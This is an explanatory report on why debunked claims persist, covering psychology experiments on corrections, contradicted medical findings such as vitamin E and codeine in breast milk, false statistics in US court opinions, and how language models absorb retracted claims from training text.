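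Researchers disagree about how much notes reduce sharing. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes two analyses by the same team. The first found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by an average of 61%, and the later one found no effect on engagement. Slaughter and colleagues' estimate is fairly convincing because they compared posts with similar histories. As a check, they also pretended that each note had appeared an hour early and, as expected, found no effect during that hour. But posts that earn a note may be more obviously false than those that don't, which could explain some of the difference.

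The system may be getting slower, because notes need ratings before they can appear and each note is getting fewer of them. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of notes submitted rose 59% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. The total number of ratings therefore grew by only about 3% (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03). The paper also reports that some posts on Bluesky, a rival network, repeated claims after a note about them had appeared on X. People who saw the claim only on Bluesky would not have seen that note.

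### The warehouse fire

People who read a correction often go on reasoning from the original claim, even when they remember the correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. The standard demonstration uses a story about a warehouse fire. In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993), Johnson and Seifert gave students this story as a series of short reports.

Early in the story, the police hear that a closet in the warehouse contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. Other reports mention thick, oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. In some versions, the police later announce that the closet was empty. After reading the story, the students answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions. The researchers counted how many answers relied on the paint and gas.

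In the second of two experiments, 81 students read one of four versions:

| Version of the story | Answers based on paint and gas | Answers based on arson |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 |
| Paint and gas, then an empty closet | 4.14 | 1.33 |
| Paint and gas, then an empty closet and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 4.33 |

The denial alone made almost no difference, although 95% of the students who read it remembered it. Adding a replacement explanation (gasoline-soaked rags near the fire) worked much better. Students who read both relied on the paint and gas only slightly more than students who had never heard of them.

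Johnson and Seifert's explanation is that people want a coherent account of events. An empty closet couldn't have caused oily smoke or explosions, so students who had no other cause fell back on the one they knew was wrong, while those told about arson had a new cause to use.

Their first experiment had ruled out the simpler explanation that students mentioned paint just because they had read about it. One group read that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders, which couldn't explain the fire. Most of them remembered this, but they averaged only 1.13 answers based on paint and gas, compared with 3.40 among students who had read the original claim and its correction.

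A replacement explanation does not erase the original claim. Students who read about the arson still mentioned the paint or gas directly 3.25 times on average, compared with 0.29 for students who never read about the paint or gas. The replacement must also be true, and scientists often don't have one. When *The Lancet* retracted Wakefield's paper on vaccines, it could not tell parents what does cause autism. Engineers have the same problem when they try to correct a language model.

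The effect is probably smaller than Johnson and Seifert's early work suggested. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, repeated a 1994 version of the experiment with 44 French speakers. Participants divided points among possible explanations. Those who had read the claim and its correction gave the false explanation 21.7 points out of 60, and those who had never read the claim gave it 15.8. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations (*d*), compared with 1.52 in the original. The sample was small, so the true effect could be anywhere from slight to large. An earlier online version found no difference between the groups, but its comparison group had also read a denial that mentioned the paint and gas.

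### How well do corrections work on average?

In experiments, corrections remove much of a claim's influence but not all of it. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that the influence remaining after a correction was small (a correlation of −0.05, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.1).

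Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were less effective when the claim came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, and when the correction came late. Retracted papers often meet all three conditions, because they appeared in journals, were cited by other papers, and were retracted only years later. But corrections work better when they come from the source of the original claim, which gives retractions an advantage because the same journal publishes both the paper and its retraction.

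Other researchers have measured how much a correction lowers belief, rather than how much influence the original claim keeps. *Fact-Checking* (2020) put the effect on political beliefs at *d* = 0.29. *How to Unring the Bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) found a moderate effect overall, but real-world claims were harder to correct than ones researchers had invented. Results from made-up stories like the warehouse fire may therefore overstate how well real corrections work.

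Corrections of false claims about science appeared to do worse. In *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (2023), Chan and Albarracín reported that attempts to debunk such claims were unsuccessful on average. After they fixed some coding mistakes, their estimate was *d* = 0.11, not significantly different from zero.

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this number mixed two measurements: how far people moved away from the false belief, counted as positive, and how much of the belief remained, counted as negative. The psychologist Joe Simmons, in *Meaningless Means #4* (2025), compared this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five pounds not lost gives zero, as if the diet had failed. When Simmons separated the two measurements,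 the correction effect was 0.48 and the remaining belief was −0.39.

Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defended the combined score. They had defined zero to mean that a correction removed as much of the false belief as it left behind, and only 28% of the experiments had measured both. The critics are right that readers could easily mistake a partial success for a failure. But Chan and Albarracín also reported a correction effect of 0.39 on its own, so the two sides agree that corrections reduce false beliefs about science. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because Chan and Albarracín found signs that researchers tend not to publish studies of corrections that didn't work.

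The effect also fades. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) found that simple reminders made it last longer. A correction's format seems to matter much less. In four experiments, *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* found little difference in effectiveness between corrections that began with the myth, began with the fact or left out the myth.

### The backfire effect

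The idea that corrections can backfire, making people believe the false claim more strongly, became popular after the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published an experiment in 2010. They gave students a mock news article in which President George W. Bush suggested that Iraq might have passed weapons of mass destruction to terrorists. Some versions added that investigators had found no stockpiles of such weapons. Conservative students who read the correction became more likely to believe that Iraq had had the weapons.

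Later studies mostly failed to find the backfire effect. In 2019, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter reported finding no backfire in experiments with more than 10,000 people on 52 political issues, which they chose partly because a backfire seemed likely. The 2010 result came from a subgroup of a small sample, so it may have been a fluke or a reaction specific to that issue at that time.

Nyhan and Reifler have since helped produce evidence against the idea that corrections backfire. With Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues, they studied belief in the myth of widespread fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. They showed fact-checks to a random selection of people, and even supporters of Donald Trump changed their views about the fraud claims. Backfires may still happen occasionally, but they are too rare to justify withholding a correction.

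The continued influence effect is a different and much better supported finding. The students who read that the closet was empty kept using the paint in their answers about as often as if they had never read the correction, but they did not become more convinced about it.

### Reach or persuasion?

A simple calculation shows which problem matters more. Suppose 100,000 people see a false claim and all of them believe it. Of these, 10% see the correction, and half of those who see it stop relying on the claim. The number of people corrected is

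100,000 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 5,000

The other 95,000 go on believing the claim. Of these, 90,000 never saw the correction and 5,000 saw it but weren't persuaded. The table shows what happens under other assumptions.

| Assumption | See the correction | Stop relying on the claim | People corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 50% | 5,000 |
| Correction persuades every reader | 10% | 100% | 10,000 |
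| Everyone sees the correction | 100% | 50% | 50,000 |
| Reach as low as Guess and colleagues found | 2.7% | 50% | 1,350 |
| Bare denial, as in the warehouse story | 10% | 8% | 800 |
| Denial with a replacement, as in the warehouse story | 10% | 77% | 7,700 |

Under the starting assumptions, corrections are limited more by how many people they reach than by how many of those people they persuade. Reaching everyone would multiply the result by ten, while persuading everyone reached would only double it. In general, the smaller of the two percentages has more room for improvement.

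The last two rows are rough conversions of Johnson and Seifert's results. Students who saw no correction gave an average of 2.22 more answers based on paint and gas than students who had read only about arson. The bare denial removed 8% of that difference, and the denial with a replacement removed 77%. These percentages are changes in a group's average answers, not shares of people who changed their minds, and the later replication suggests that the experiment exaggerated the problem. Still, a bare denial can be so weak that failing to persuade people limits a correction as seriously as failing to reach them.

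The calculation also assumes that believers are as likely as anyone else to see the correction. If people who already doubt a claim are the most likely to look for a fact-check, fewer believers will see it, and the correction will change fewer minds than the table suggests.

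## Why do debunked medical and legal claims persist in practice?

Doctors and lawyers often act on debunked claims because they rely on a line in a guideline, a warning on a drug label or a sentence in a Supreme Court opinion, and few have time to check the evidence behind it. Some specialists know the contrary evidence but dispute it. In law, errors also persist because a court can overrule a legal rule but has no regular way to withdraw a mistaken fact from an old opinion.

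### Vitamin E after the trials

Later research contradicts even famous medical studies fairly often. In *Contradicted and initially stronger effects in highly cited clinical research* (2005), John Ioannidis examined clinical studies from 1990 to 2003 that other papers had cited more than 1,000 times. Later work contradicted seven of them (16%) and found weaker effects for another seven, according to MM+M's *Study finds nearly one-third of journal research contradicted*. The headline's "nearly one-third" combines the two groups, but a treatment with a smaller benefit than first reported may still be worth having.

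*Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis, 2007) examined how researchers kept writing about three contradicted claims. The main one was that vitamin E prevents heart disease. Two 1993 studies had found 37% fewer heart attacks and similar events among men who took it, and 41% fewer among women. But these studies only observed people who had chosen whether to take the vitamin, and those who take supplements may be healthier in other ways.

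Randomised trials avoid that problem by assigning the treatment by chance. The most cited trial to contradict the vitamin E claim, HOPE, appeared in January 2000 and found no benefit. People given vitamin E had 5% more cardiovascular events, with a margin of error from 5% fewer to 16% more, which rules out a benefit close to the one originally claimed. By the end of 2004, a meta-analysis had linked high doses to a slightly higher risk of death.

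The researchers took articles that cited the 1993 studies and classed each as favourable to vitamin E, unfavourable or undecided. They did the same for claims that beta-carotene prevents cancer, which trials had contradicted by 1996, and that oestrogen prevents dementia, which a large trial contradicted in 2004.

| Claim and year of the citing articles | Articles | Favourable | Undecided | Unfavourable |
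|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin E, 1997 | 53 | 77.4% | 20.8% | 1.9% |
| Vitamin E, 2001 | 56 | 57.1% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Vitamin E, 2005 | 56 | 50.0% | 16.1% | 33.9% |
| Beta-carotene, 2006 | 16 | 62.5% | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| Oestrogen, 2006 | 47 | 61.7% | 29.8% | 8.5% |

These shares probably overstate support in the field as a whole, because people who still believe a claim are more likely to cite the study that proposed it. Many researchers had stopped citing the vitamin E studies. By 2006 the studies' yearly citations had fallen to 20% of the peak, while other articles from the same journal and year still received 55% as many as in 1997. To check for this bias, Tatsioni and colleagues also examined 29 articles from 2005 that cited the HOPE trial. Only 12 were unfavourable to vitamin E, and six were still favourable.

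Much of the support came from articles that didn't cite the contrary evidence. Of the 68 articles from 2001 and 2005 that cited the 1993 studies but not HOPE, 50 were favourable, compared with 10 of the 44 that cited both. For beta-carotene, nine of the ten favourable articles cited none of the trials against it, a decade after those trials appeared. These counts can't show whether the authors had missed the trials or knew of them and left them out.

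Other authors did discuss the trials but discounted them. They argued that the trials had used synthetic vitamin E instead of the natural form, given the wrong dose, treated people whose disease was too advanced, or stopped too soon. Any one of these objections could be right, and a trial of one dose in one group of patients can't rule out every possible benefit. But the defenders raised almost every objection available, and Tatsioni and colleagues thought that people determined to defend a belief at all costs would do the same.

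Articles in specialist journals were also more likely to favour vitamin E (96 of 140) than those in general medical journals (5 of 25). Specialists have often built their own research on the original claim, so they have more to lose by abandoning it. By then, practice guidelines did not recommend vitamin E, even though part of the research literature still favoured it.

### Five sentences about addiction

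A claim can also be false even when its source is sound. In 1980, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They examined the records of 11,882 hospital patients who received at least one opioid and found four well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, a rate of about 0.03%. The letter did not report doses, how long patients took the drugs, or what happened to them after they went home.

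*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) traced 608 citations of Porter and Jick's 1980 letter. Other letters that the journal published around the same time had a median of 11. Citations rose considerably after OxyContin, a long-acting opioid pill, came on the market in the mid-1990s. Of the citing articles, 439 (72%) used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (81%) did not mention that Porter and Jick's patients had been in hospital.

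Omitting the word "hospitalised" changes the claim. Hospital staff control how much of a drug a patient takes, and often give it for only a few days, so a doctor can learn very little from the finding about someone with chronic back pain who takes pills at home for years. An author who left out the word could falsely reassure readers while reporting the count accurately.

In 2017 the journal added a note warning readers that authors had cited the letter heavily and uncritically. It had no reason to retract the letter, since nobody had shown that the count was wrong. Leung and colleagues believed that these citations had contributed to the North American opioid crisis by making doctors less worried about addiction. That is plausible, but citations don't measure how many prescriptions the letter influenced, and drug companies were spreading the same message through their sales staff. In 2007,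 three executives and an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, which made OxyContin, pleaded guilty to federal charges of misbranding the drug, after staff had played down its risk of addiction.

### Codeine and breast milk

The opposite error, exaggerating the danger of an opioid, lasted almost as long. In 2006, *The Lancet* published a case report on a baby boy who had died the year before in Toronto. His mother had been taking Tylenol 3, which contains codeine. The body converts some codeine into morphine, and genetic tests indicated that hers did so unusually fast. Gideon Koren, a paediatrician at the Hospital for Sick Children, and his colleagues concluded that morphine in her milk had killed the baby.

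Koren later wrote in *Opiates and Sedatives During Breastfeeding* that the report had dramatically changed the longstanding view that opioids were safe for breastfeeding mothers. Springer Publishing's *Codeine and Breastfeeding* describes how this one case led to warnings around the world and became a basis for teaching and regulation. In 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised mothers not to breastfeed while taking codeine.

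Retraction Watch's *Lancet flags long-scrutinized report of infant poisoned by opioids in breast milk* (2026) recounts that toxicologist Nicholas Bateman and colleagues questioned as early as 2008 whether milk could carry a fatal dose of morphine. Koren's team answered that the mother's rapid metabolism explained the dose. In 2020, Jonathan Zipursky and David Juurlink pointed out that the baby's blood contained about 100 times as much codeine as milk could be expected to supply. Rapid metabolism can't explain that, because a mother who converts codeine quickly has less of it left to pass on. The drug may therefore have reached the baby some other way, but the measurement doesn't show how.

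The journals responded differently. *Canadian Family Physician* and the *Canadian Pharmacists Journal* consulted two outside experts and retracted related articles by Koren. *The Lancet* passed the complaint to Koren's former hospital, which decided it was a "scientific disagreement". The case reopened in January 2026, when Parvaz Madadi, a former student of Koren's, alleged that Koren had falsified toxicology data. Madadi has since written about the affair in *20 years later, reflections on the retracted Lancet case report* (2026). *The Lancet* issued an expression of concern in February and asked the hospital to investigate again.

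According to Retraction Watch's *Lancet retracts report by former SickKids pediatrician on infant's death* (2026), the investigators concluded this time that the authors had falsified the report by omitting key data. The journal retracted it in November 2026, eighteen years after printing Bateman's objections. Alberga's *The fallout of a Lancet study retracted* (2026) lists the missing data as the codeine and acetaminophen levels in the baby's blood and the presence of codeine in his stomach. The baby's mother had earlier given The New Yorker an original draft by Koren to show that nobody had tried to conceal the codeine level (*Did a Celebrated Researcher Obscure a Baby's Poisoning?*).

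The retraction removes the best-known evidence that opioids in breast milk can poison infants, but the stronger case against the claim is pharmacological. Zipursky and Juurlink (2020) argued that several lines of evidence make such poisoning extremely improbable. Alberga reports that the retraction has reopened the debate among doctors.

Meanwhile, the claim had gained other support. In 2010, Koren and Michael Rieder published a case in *Paediatrics & Child Health* about an infant they called "Baby Boy Blue". The baby was invented for teaching, but the journal printed no disclaimer. The Investigative Journalism Bureau's *'Deeply troubling': Pediatric journal's fictional cases affect more than 2,000 studies* found that the article circulated for years as genuine clinical evidence. *The New Yorker* reported that at least one court case and a doctoral thesis cited it. Retracting the *Lancet*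 report does not affect those citations.

Unnecessary caution also does harm. Zipursky said doctors increasingly replaced codeine after childbirth with stronger opioids such as oxycodone and hydromorphone, which may put mothers at greater risk of addiction and toddlers at risk if they find the pills. Juurlink told Retraction Watch that millions of babies had missed out on breastfeeding because of the claim, though this is his own estimate and nobody has counted them. He also said pathologists had wrongly attributed other infant deaths to milk. This is especially serious because an investigator who accepts milk as the cause of death may stop looking for another one.

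### Why medical practice is slow to change

A guideline can remain in use long after its evidence has changed, because a committee has to meet, review the research and agree on new wording to update it. *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Shekelle et al., 2001) reviewed 17 American guidelines and estimated that half would be out of date within about six years. A retracted trial can also remain in a systematic review that a guideline committee trusts, so nobody on the committee sees the retraction notice.

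Warnings are probably harder to remove than to add. A regulator can justify a new warning with one alarming case, but removing it requires evidence of safety, which takes longer to collect. Officials also risk more by dropping a warning that proves right than by keeping one that proves wrong. The codeine case fits this pattern. A single death was enough to change advice in many countries, and twelve years of published objections before 2020 did little to reverse it.

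Medical students learn many rules without learning which study supports each one. A doctor who remembers that codeine is dangerous for breastfed babies would have no reason to connect that rule with a *Lancet* retraction two decades later. Textbooks also delay corrections, because each one has to wait for the next edition and older copies remain available.

Payment rules can preserve an outdated approach even after doctors have changed their minds. In 2011, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention called overdoses of prescription painkillers an epidemic. The following year, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, began basing a small part of hospitals' income on patient surveys, which included questions about how well staff had controlled pain. Many doctors complained that this rewarded them for prescribing opioids. From October 2017, Medicare no longer used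 the pain questions to set payments, although there was little evidence that they had increased prescribing.

### How lawyers check whether a case still holds

Lawyers have a more formal system for dealing with outdated authority. In countries such as the US and Britain, courts follow precedent, so judges must apply the legal rules set by higher courts in the same system. A US Supreme Court ruling on federal law binds every American court. A federal appeals court's ruling binds the trial courts in its region, but judges elsewhere can ignore it, though they may find it persuasive.

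A case can lose its authority when a higher court reverses the decision on appeal, a later court overrules its legal rule in a different case, or a legislature changes the law. Often it loses only part of its authority. For example, a later court might reject an opinion's answer to one of five legal questions and leave the other four answers intact. The original text stays in the law reports either way.

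Lawyers check how later courts have treated a case with a citator, a database that lists the later decisions citing it and labels each one's treatment of it, such as "followed", "criticised" or "overruled". A red symbol usually means that at least part of the case is no longer good law. The American version began in 1873 as gummed slips that Frank Shepard sold to lawyers to stick in the margins of their books. Its successor, Shepard's, now competes with KeyCite, on the research service Westlaw, and BCite, on Bloomberg Law.

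Citators make many mistakes. Paul Hellyer, a law librarian, compared all three in *Evaluating Shepard's, KeyCite, and BCite for Case Validation Accuracy* (2018). He took 357 pairs of cases in which at least one citator had recorded that the later case treated the earlier one negatively, then read the opinions to judge the labels. All three agreed that the treatment was negative in only 15% of the pairs. Shepard's missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, KeyCite about two thirds, and BCite slightly more. BCite also did worst on the most serious errors, but Shepard's and KeyCite did not differ significantly on those.

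Some of the disagreement is about degree. One editor may read a passage as "distinguished", meaning the judge found the earlier case different enough not to apply, while another reads it as criticism. Judges also sometimes abandon a rule without naming the case it came from, so editors have little to label. Hellyer's sample could not include negative treatments that all three products missed, so the real error rates may have been higher. But the test is now eight years old and the products may have improved, so the figures are not a reliable way to rank them today.

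The rates resemble the disagreement between databases of retracted papers, because citators and those databases both depend on someone noticing that a source has lost its standing and recording it correctly. A lawyer who sees no warning symbol still has to read the later cases. Even a perfect citator would track only what courts have done to a legal rule, not whether the facts in an opinion are true.

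### "Frightening and high"

American courts have repeated for more than twenty years the false claim that up to 80% of untreated sex offenders commit new sex crimes. In *"Frightening and High": The Supreme Court's Crucial Mistake About Sex Crime Statistics*, Ira Ellman and Tara Ellman (2015) traced the claim to a magazine.

| Year | Where the claim appeared | Support it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | An article in *Psychology Today* | None |
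| 1988 | A US Justice Department handbook on treating sex offenders in prison | The 1986 article |
| 2002 | The Supreme Court's lead opinion in *McKune v. Lile* | The 1988 handbook |
| 2003 | The Supreme Court's opinion in *Smith v. Doe* | *McKune v. Lile* |

Two people who worked in a treatment programme at an Oregon prison wrote the magazine article. They stated, without data or a reference, that as many as 80% of untreated offenders reoffend after release. The sentence was an aside in an article meant to encourage treatment.

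In *McKune v. Lile*, a Kansas prisoner refused to join a treatment programme because it required him to admit past crimes. The federal government cited the handbook in a brief supporting the state. Justice Anthony Kennedy repeated the 80% figure in an opinion for four of the nine justices, and called the risk of reoffending "frightening and high". A year later, in *Smith v. Doe*, a majority quoted that phrase when it allowed Alaska to put people on a public register for crimes committed before the registration law existed. Ellman and Ellman found the phrase in 91 court opinions and in briefs from 101 cases.

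Measured rates are far lower. *Recidivism of Sex Offenders Released from Prison in 1994* (Langan, Schmitt and Durose, 2003) followed 9,691 men released in 15 American states. Within three years, police had arrested 5.3% of them for another sex crime. Three years is short, and many victims never go to the police, so the true rate must be higher. *Sex Offender Recidivism: A Simple Question* (Harris and Hanson, 2004) pooled ten groups of offenders and found new charges or convictions for 14% after five years and 24% after fifteen. Unreported crimes would raise these figures too, but no measurement of this kind supports a rate near 80% for offenders in general.

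The mistake got through partly because appeal judges often take general facts, such as reoffending rates, from briefs that nobody has tested by questioning witnesses, as each side can at a trial. Once the Supreme Court had accepted the figure, a lawyer in a lower court could cite the Court instead of the handbook, which made the source harder to see. A researcher who copies a reference without opening the paper does much the same, but a lower-court judge has a stronger reason to trust the authority.

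Lower courts can consider newer evidence if a lawyer presents it. In *Does v. Snyder* (2016), a federal appeals court noted that recent studies cast significant doubt on the "frightening and high" claim, and stopped Michigan from applying parts of its registration law retroactively. That ruling binds courts in only four states. *Smith v. Doe* remains good law, so a citator would not mark it as overruled, and its text contains no warning about the statistic.

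### The retracted abortion-pill papers

In 2023, the Texas judge Matthew Kacsmaryk relied on a study that its publisher later retracted when he ruled against the FDA's approval of mifepristone, one of the two drugs usually used in a medication abortion. Michigan Public's *Research at the heart of a federal case against the abortion pill* (2024) reported that the ruling cited the study three times. The study used claims to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to count emergency-room visits in the month after an abortion, and found a much higher rate of complications than similar studies had.

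The publisher, Sage, retracted the study and two other papers by the same group on 5 February 2024, about ten months after the ruling. According to Good Morning America, Sage found "fundamental problems" with the methods, errors in the analysis and misleading presentation of the data, and said these invalidated the authors' conclusions. Sage also concluded that its own peer review had been compromised. Emergency-room visits are also an uncertain measure of harm, because some patients go to ask whether their bleeding is normal and need no treatment.

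The ten authors reject this account. *Studnicki v. Sage Publications*, a statement from Alliance Defending Freedom, the conservative legal group representing them, says that the papers passed double-blind peer review and that the journal's editor in chief had praised two of them. The authors maintain that they disclosed their links to anti-abortion organisations during the review, and that Sage acted only after a complaint prompted by the Texas ruling. They believe Sage punished them for their views. The journal also removed the lead author, James Studnicki, from its editorial board. Their court petition, quoted by News From The States, describes "enormous and incalculable harm" to their reputations and ability to publish.

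The authors sued Sage in October 2024 to force it into arbitration, in which a private decision-maker settles a dispute instead of a court. They allege that Sage breached California's anti-discrimination law by applying its retraction standards inconsistently because it perceived the authors as "pro-life". Retraction Watch's *Lawsuit over retraction of abortion pill papers heads toward arbitration decision* (2026) reported in mid-September that a conference was due that month.

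An arbitrator could agree with the authors about discrimination without finding that their study was right, because a publisher can single out a paper for bad reasons and still find real errors in it. The evidence that mifepristone is safe comes from other research. Ushma Upadhyay, a public health scientist at the University of California, San Francisco, told Scientific American that more than five million people in the US have used the drug and that it has an excellent safety record. Upadhyay also accused Kacsmaryk of choosing a few papers that fitted his beliefs.

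The courts have never settled what the retraction means for the ruling. An appeals court blocked part of the ruling within days, before the retraction, and kept mifepristone on the market with restrictions. In June 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the whole challenge because the doctors and groups who brought it had no legal standing to sue. The justices did not need to decide whether the evidence was sound.

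The wider dispute continues without them. Mulvihill (2026), in *Pills are keeping abortion accessible even where it's banned*, reported that a federal appeals court was due to hear a case brought by Louisiana and a woman who says someone coerced her into taking abortion pills. Florida and Texas have filed another lawsuit over the FDA's rules, and Idaho, Kansas and Missouri have filed a third. Prescribing rules will stay the same until the Supreme Court considers the Louisiana case again, unless the FDA changes them. In 2024, a commentator told Good Morning America that the retraction would hardly matter to the judges because each side already expected to disagree about the facts.

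### What courts can take back

Courts can change practice much faster than medical journals can. When the Supreme Court overrules a precedent, every American judge has to stop applying the old rule, even those who disagree. A retraction in *The Lancet* doesn't require doctors to do anything, and the guideline committees and regulators who relied on the paper must each decide whether to act.

Journals can correct factual errors more easily than courts can. A journal can attach a notice to a paper twenty years after publication, as *The Lancet* did with the codeine report. Courts have no equivalent for an opinion that relies on a false statistic or a retracted study. A losing party can ask for a rehearing, but only within weeks, and an appeal usually depends on whether the result was legally right. If a higher court reverses a decision for some other reason, as happened with mifepristone, it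 may never address the factual passages.

The Supreme Court occasionally corrects an opinion soon after issuing it. In *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008), the justices banned the death penalty for raping a child, partly because they counted few jurisdictions that allowed it. They had overlooked a 2006 federal law that permitted it in the military. A blogger noticed within days. The Court amended the opinion that October but refused to rehear the case, because the justices in the majority did not think the law changed the result.

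Factual errors discovered after a court opinion is published stay in its text. In *Demore v. Kim* (2003), the Supreme Court allowed the government to detain certain immigrants without a bail hearing, partly because government figures suggested that detention was short, lasting about five months when an immigrant appealed. In 2016 the Justice Department wrote to the Court that it had made mistakes and that the average in those cases had been 382 days. The person who lost had no way to reopen the case on that basis, and the published opinion still contains the five-month figure.

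## How does a withdrawn claim enter a model, and can it be kept out of training?

A language model picks up a withdrawn claim from the many texts that repeat it, most of which carry no warning. Developers can easily delete a retracted paper from the training data, but deleting the reviews, abstracts, news stories and court opinions that repeat its claim is much harder. The best-documented attempt at filtering removed a whole topic rather than a single claim.

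### How repetition teaches a model a claim

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, followed this process one training step at a time. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, a model whose makers publish its training text, and continued training them with invented passages mixed in, including one about the fortieth government of Mars. Because the facts were fictional, the model could not have learned them earlier. After each step, the researchers measured the log probability the model gave to the last few words of a test sentence, such as "Zorgon's leadership" at the end of a sentence about Martian politics.

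Because training lowers the loss, each update on a passage should make its words more likely. A rise of 0.7 in the log probability doubles the probability. Chang and colleagues saw a clear jump each time the model trained on a passage, followed by a decline as training moved on to other text. To track the decline, they calculated how much of the gain was left:

share kept = (log p now − log p before the first exposure) / (log p at its peak − log p before the first exposure)

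A value of 1 means the model has kept the whole gain, and 0 means it has lost all of it. The share kept fell quickly at first and then more and more slowly. When the same passage came up ten times, 100 steps apart, the gains built up because each arrived before the last had faded. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is why models learn little about obscure subjects, which come up too rarely for the gains to add up.

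Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases, but the model forgot them faster, and the two ended up at a similar level. After training on paraphrases, the model did almost as well on a reworded test sentence as on the original wording. A popular research finding also reaches a model largely as paraphrases, because each author who cites it words it slightly differently.

Repetition alone does not explain which facts a model gains or loses during training, according to *LMEnt* (2025), which describes tools for linking a model's knowledge to passages in its training text. For successive stretches of training, the researchers counted how often the subject of a question and its answer appeared together, then checked which facts the model had gained or lost. They suggest that when a fact first appears and how texts refer to its subject may also matter.

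Training could still favour the truth if true statements were easier to predict than false ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with small models and 5,000 maths problems. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then calculated

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + the sum of P for every possible wrong solution)

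A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights scored 59.0%, so it leaned towards the correct solutions. When the errors all followed the same false rule, it scored 48.8%, and Krestnikov traced the small shortfall to the false solutions being shorter. Three smaller models did not lean towards the correct solutions in either case. Correct solutions were favoured over those following one other false rule, and Krestnikov could not say why.

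Arithmetic is very different from medicine, but a retracted finding resembles the false rule more than the random errors. Authors who cite a fabricated trial all report the same result, so their sentences support each other.

### Why a retraction notice may leave the claim alone

Training on a retraction notice makes a model more likely to produce the word "retracted" after the paper's title. The notice may have little effect when someone asks a chatbot whether soy labels spoil the taste of food, because the question doesn't include the title.

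*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this kind of learning can be narrow. The researchers finetuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each. For some facts the name always came first, and for others the description did. They then tested the model on each fact in both directions, giving the name and asking for the description, and the reverse.

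| Order in the training text | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the researchers gave a description to a model trained only on text that put the name first, the model was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. It could easily reverse a fact stated in the prompt, so the problem lay in what it had stored during training.

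Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named, it could identify the celebrity only 33% of the time. This test is less conclusive because OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals.

The cause seems to be the direction of training. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that a model that predicts text from left to right learns from the sentence "A is B" to produce B after A, but the sentence doesn't directly train it to produce A after B.

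Later researchers found ways to reduce the problem:

- Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the order reversed but names kept intact. Their models did far better on reversed questions.
- Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added sentences that carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". This raised a small model's success on reversed questions from almost zero to 50%.
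- Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, hid words from the model and trained it to fill them in from the text on both sides. On facts about fictional celebrities, accuracy in reverse rose from near zero to 45.0% in one model and 86.4% in another.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked inside their models and found little sign of a single stored fact that worked in both directions. The models appeared to store each direction separately. If training never required a model to predict the name, its accuracy in reverse stayed at 0%.

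None of these experiments used retraction notices, and a notice is not simply a claim in reverse. But training on "A is B" can fail to teach a model "B is A", so training on "this paper is retracted" may not weaken a claim the model has learned from a hundred other articles. A notice that restated the claim and explained what was wrong with it would probably work better, because it would connect the correction to the words people use when they ask about the subject.

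A weak link in a model between a notice and a claim is sometimes appropriate. The soy-label notice, for example, concerns copying, which is not evidence against the claim.

### Sixty-six sentences to one

The citation data from biomedicine give a rough idea of how badly warnings are outnumbered. Hsiao and Schneider found 48,134 sentences citing retracted papers, of which 722 acknowledged the retraction:

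722 / 48,134 = 1.5%

(48,134 − 722) / 722 ≈ 66

About one sentence in 67 (1.5%) carried a warning. This is lower than the 5.4% among later citations because it includes 28,439 sentences from before the year of retraction, when there was nothing to acknowledge. The articles containing those sentences are still in the archive, and a model can train on them like any others.

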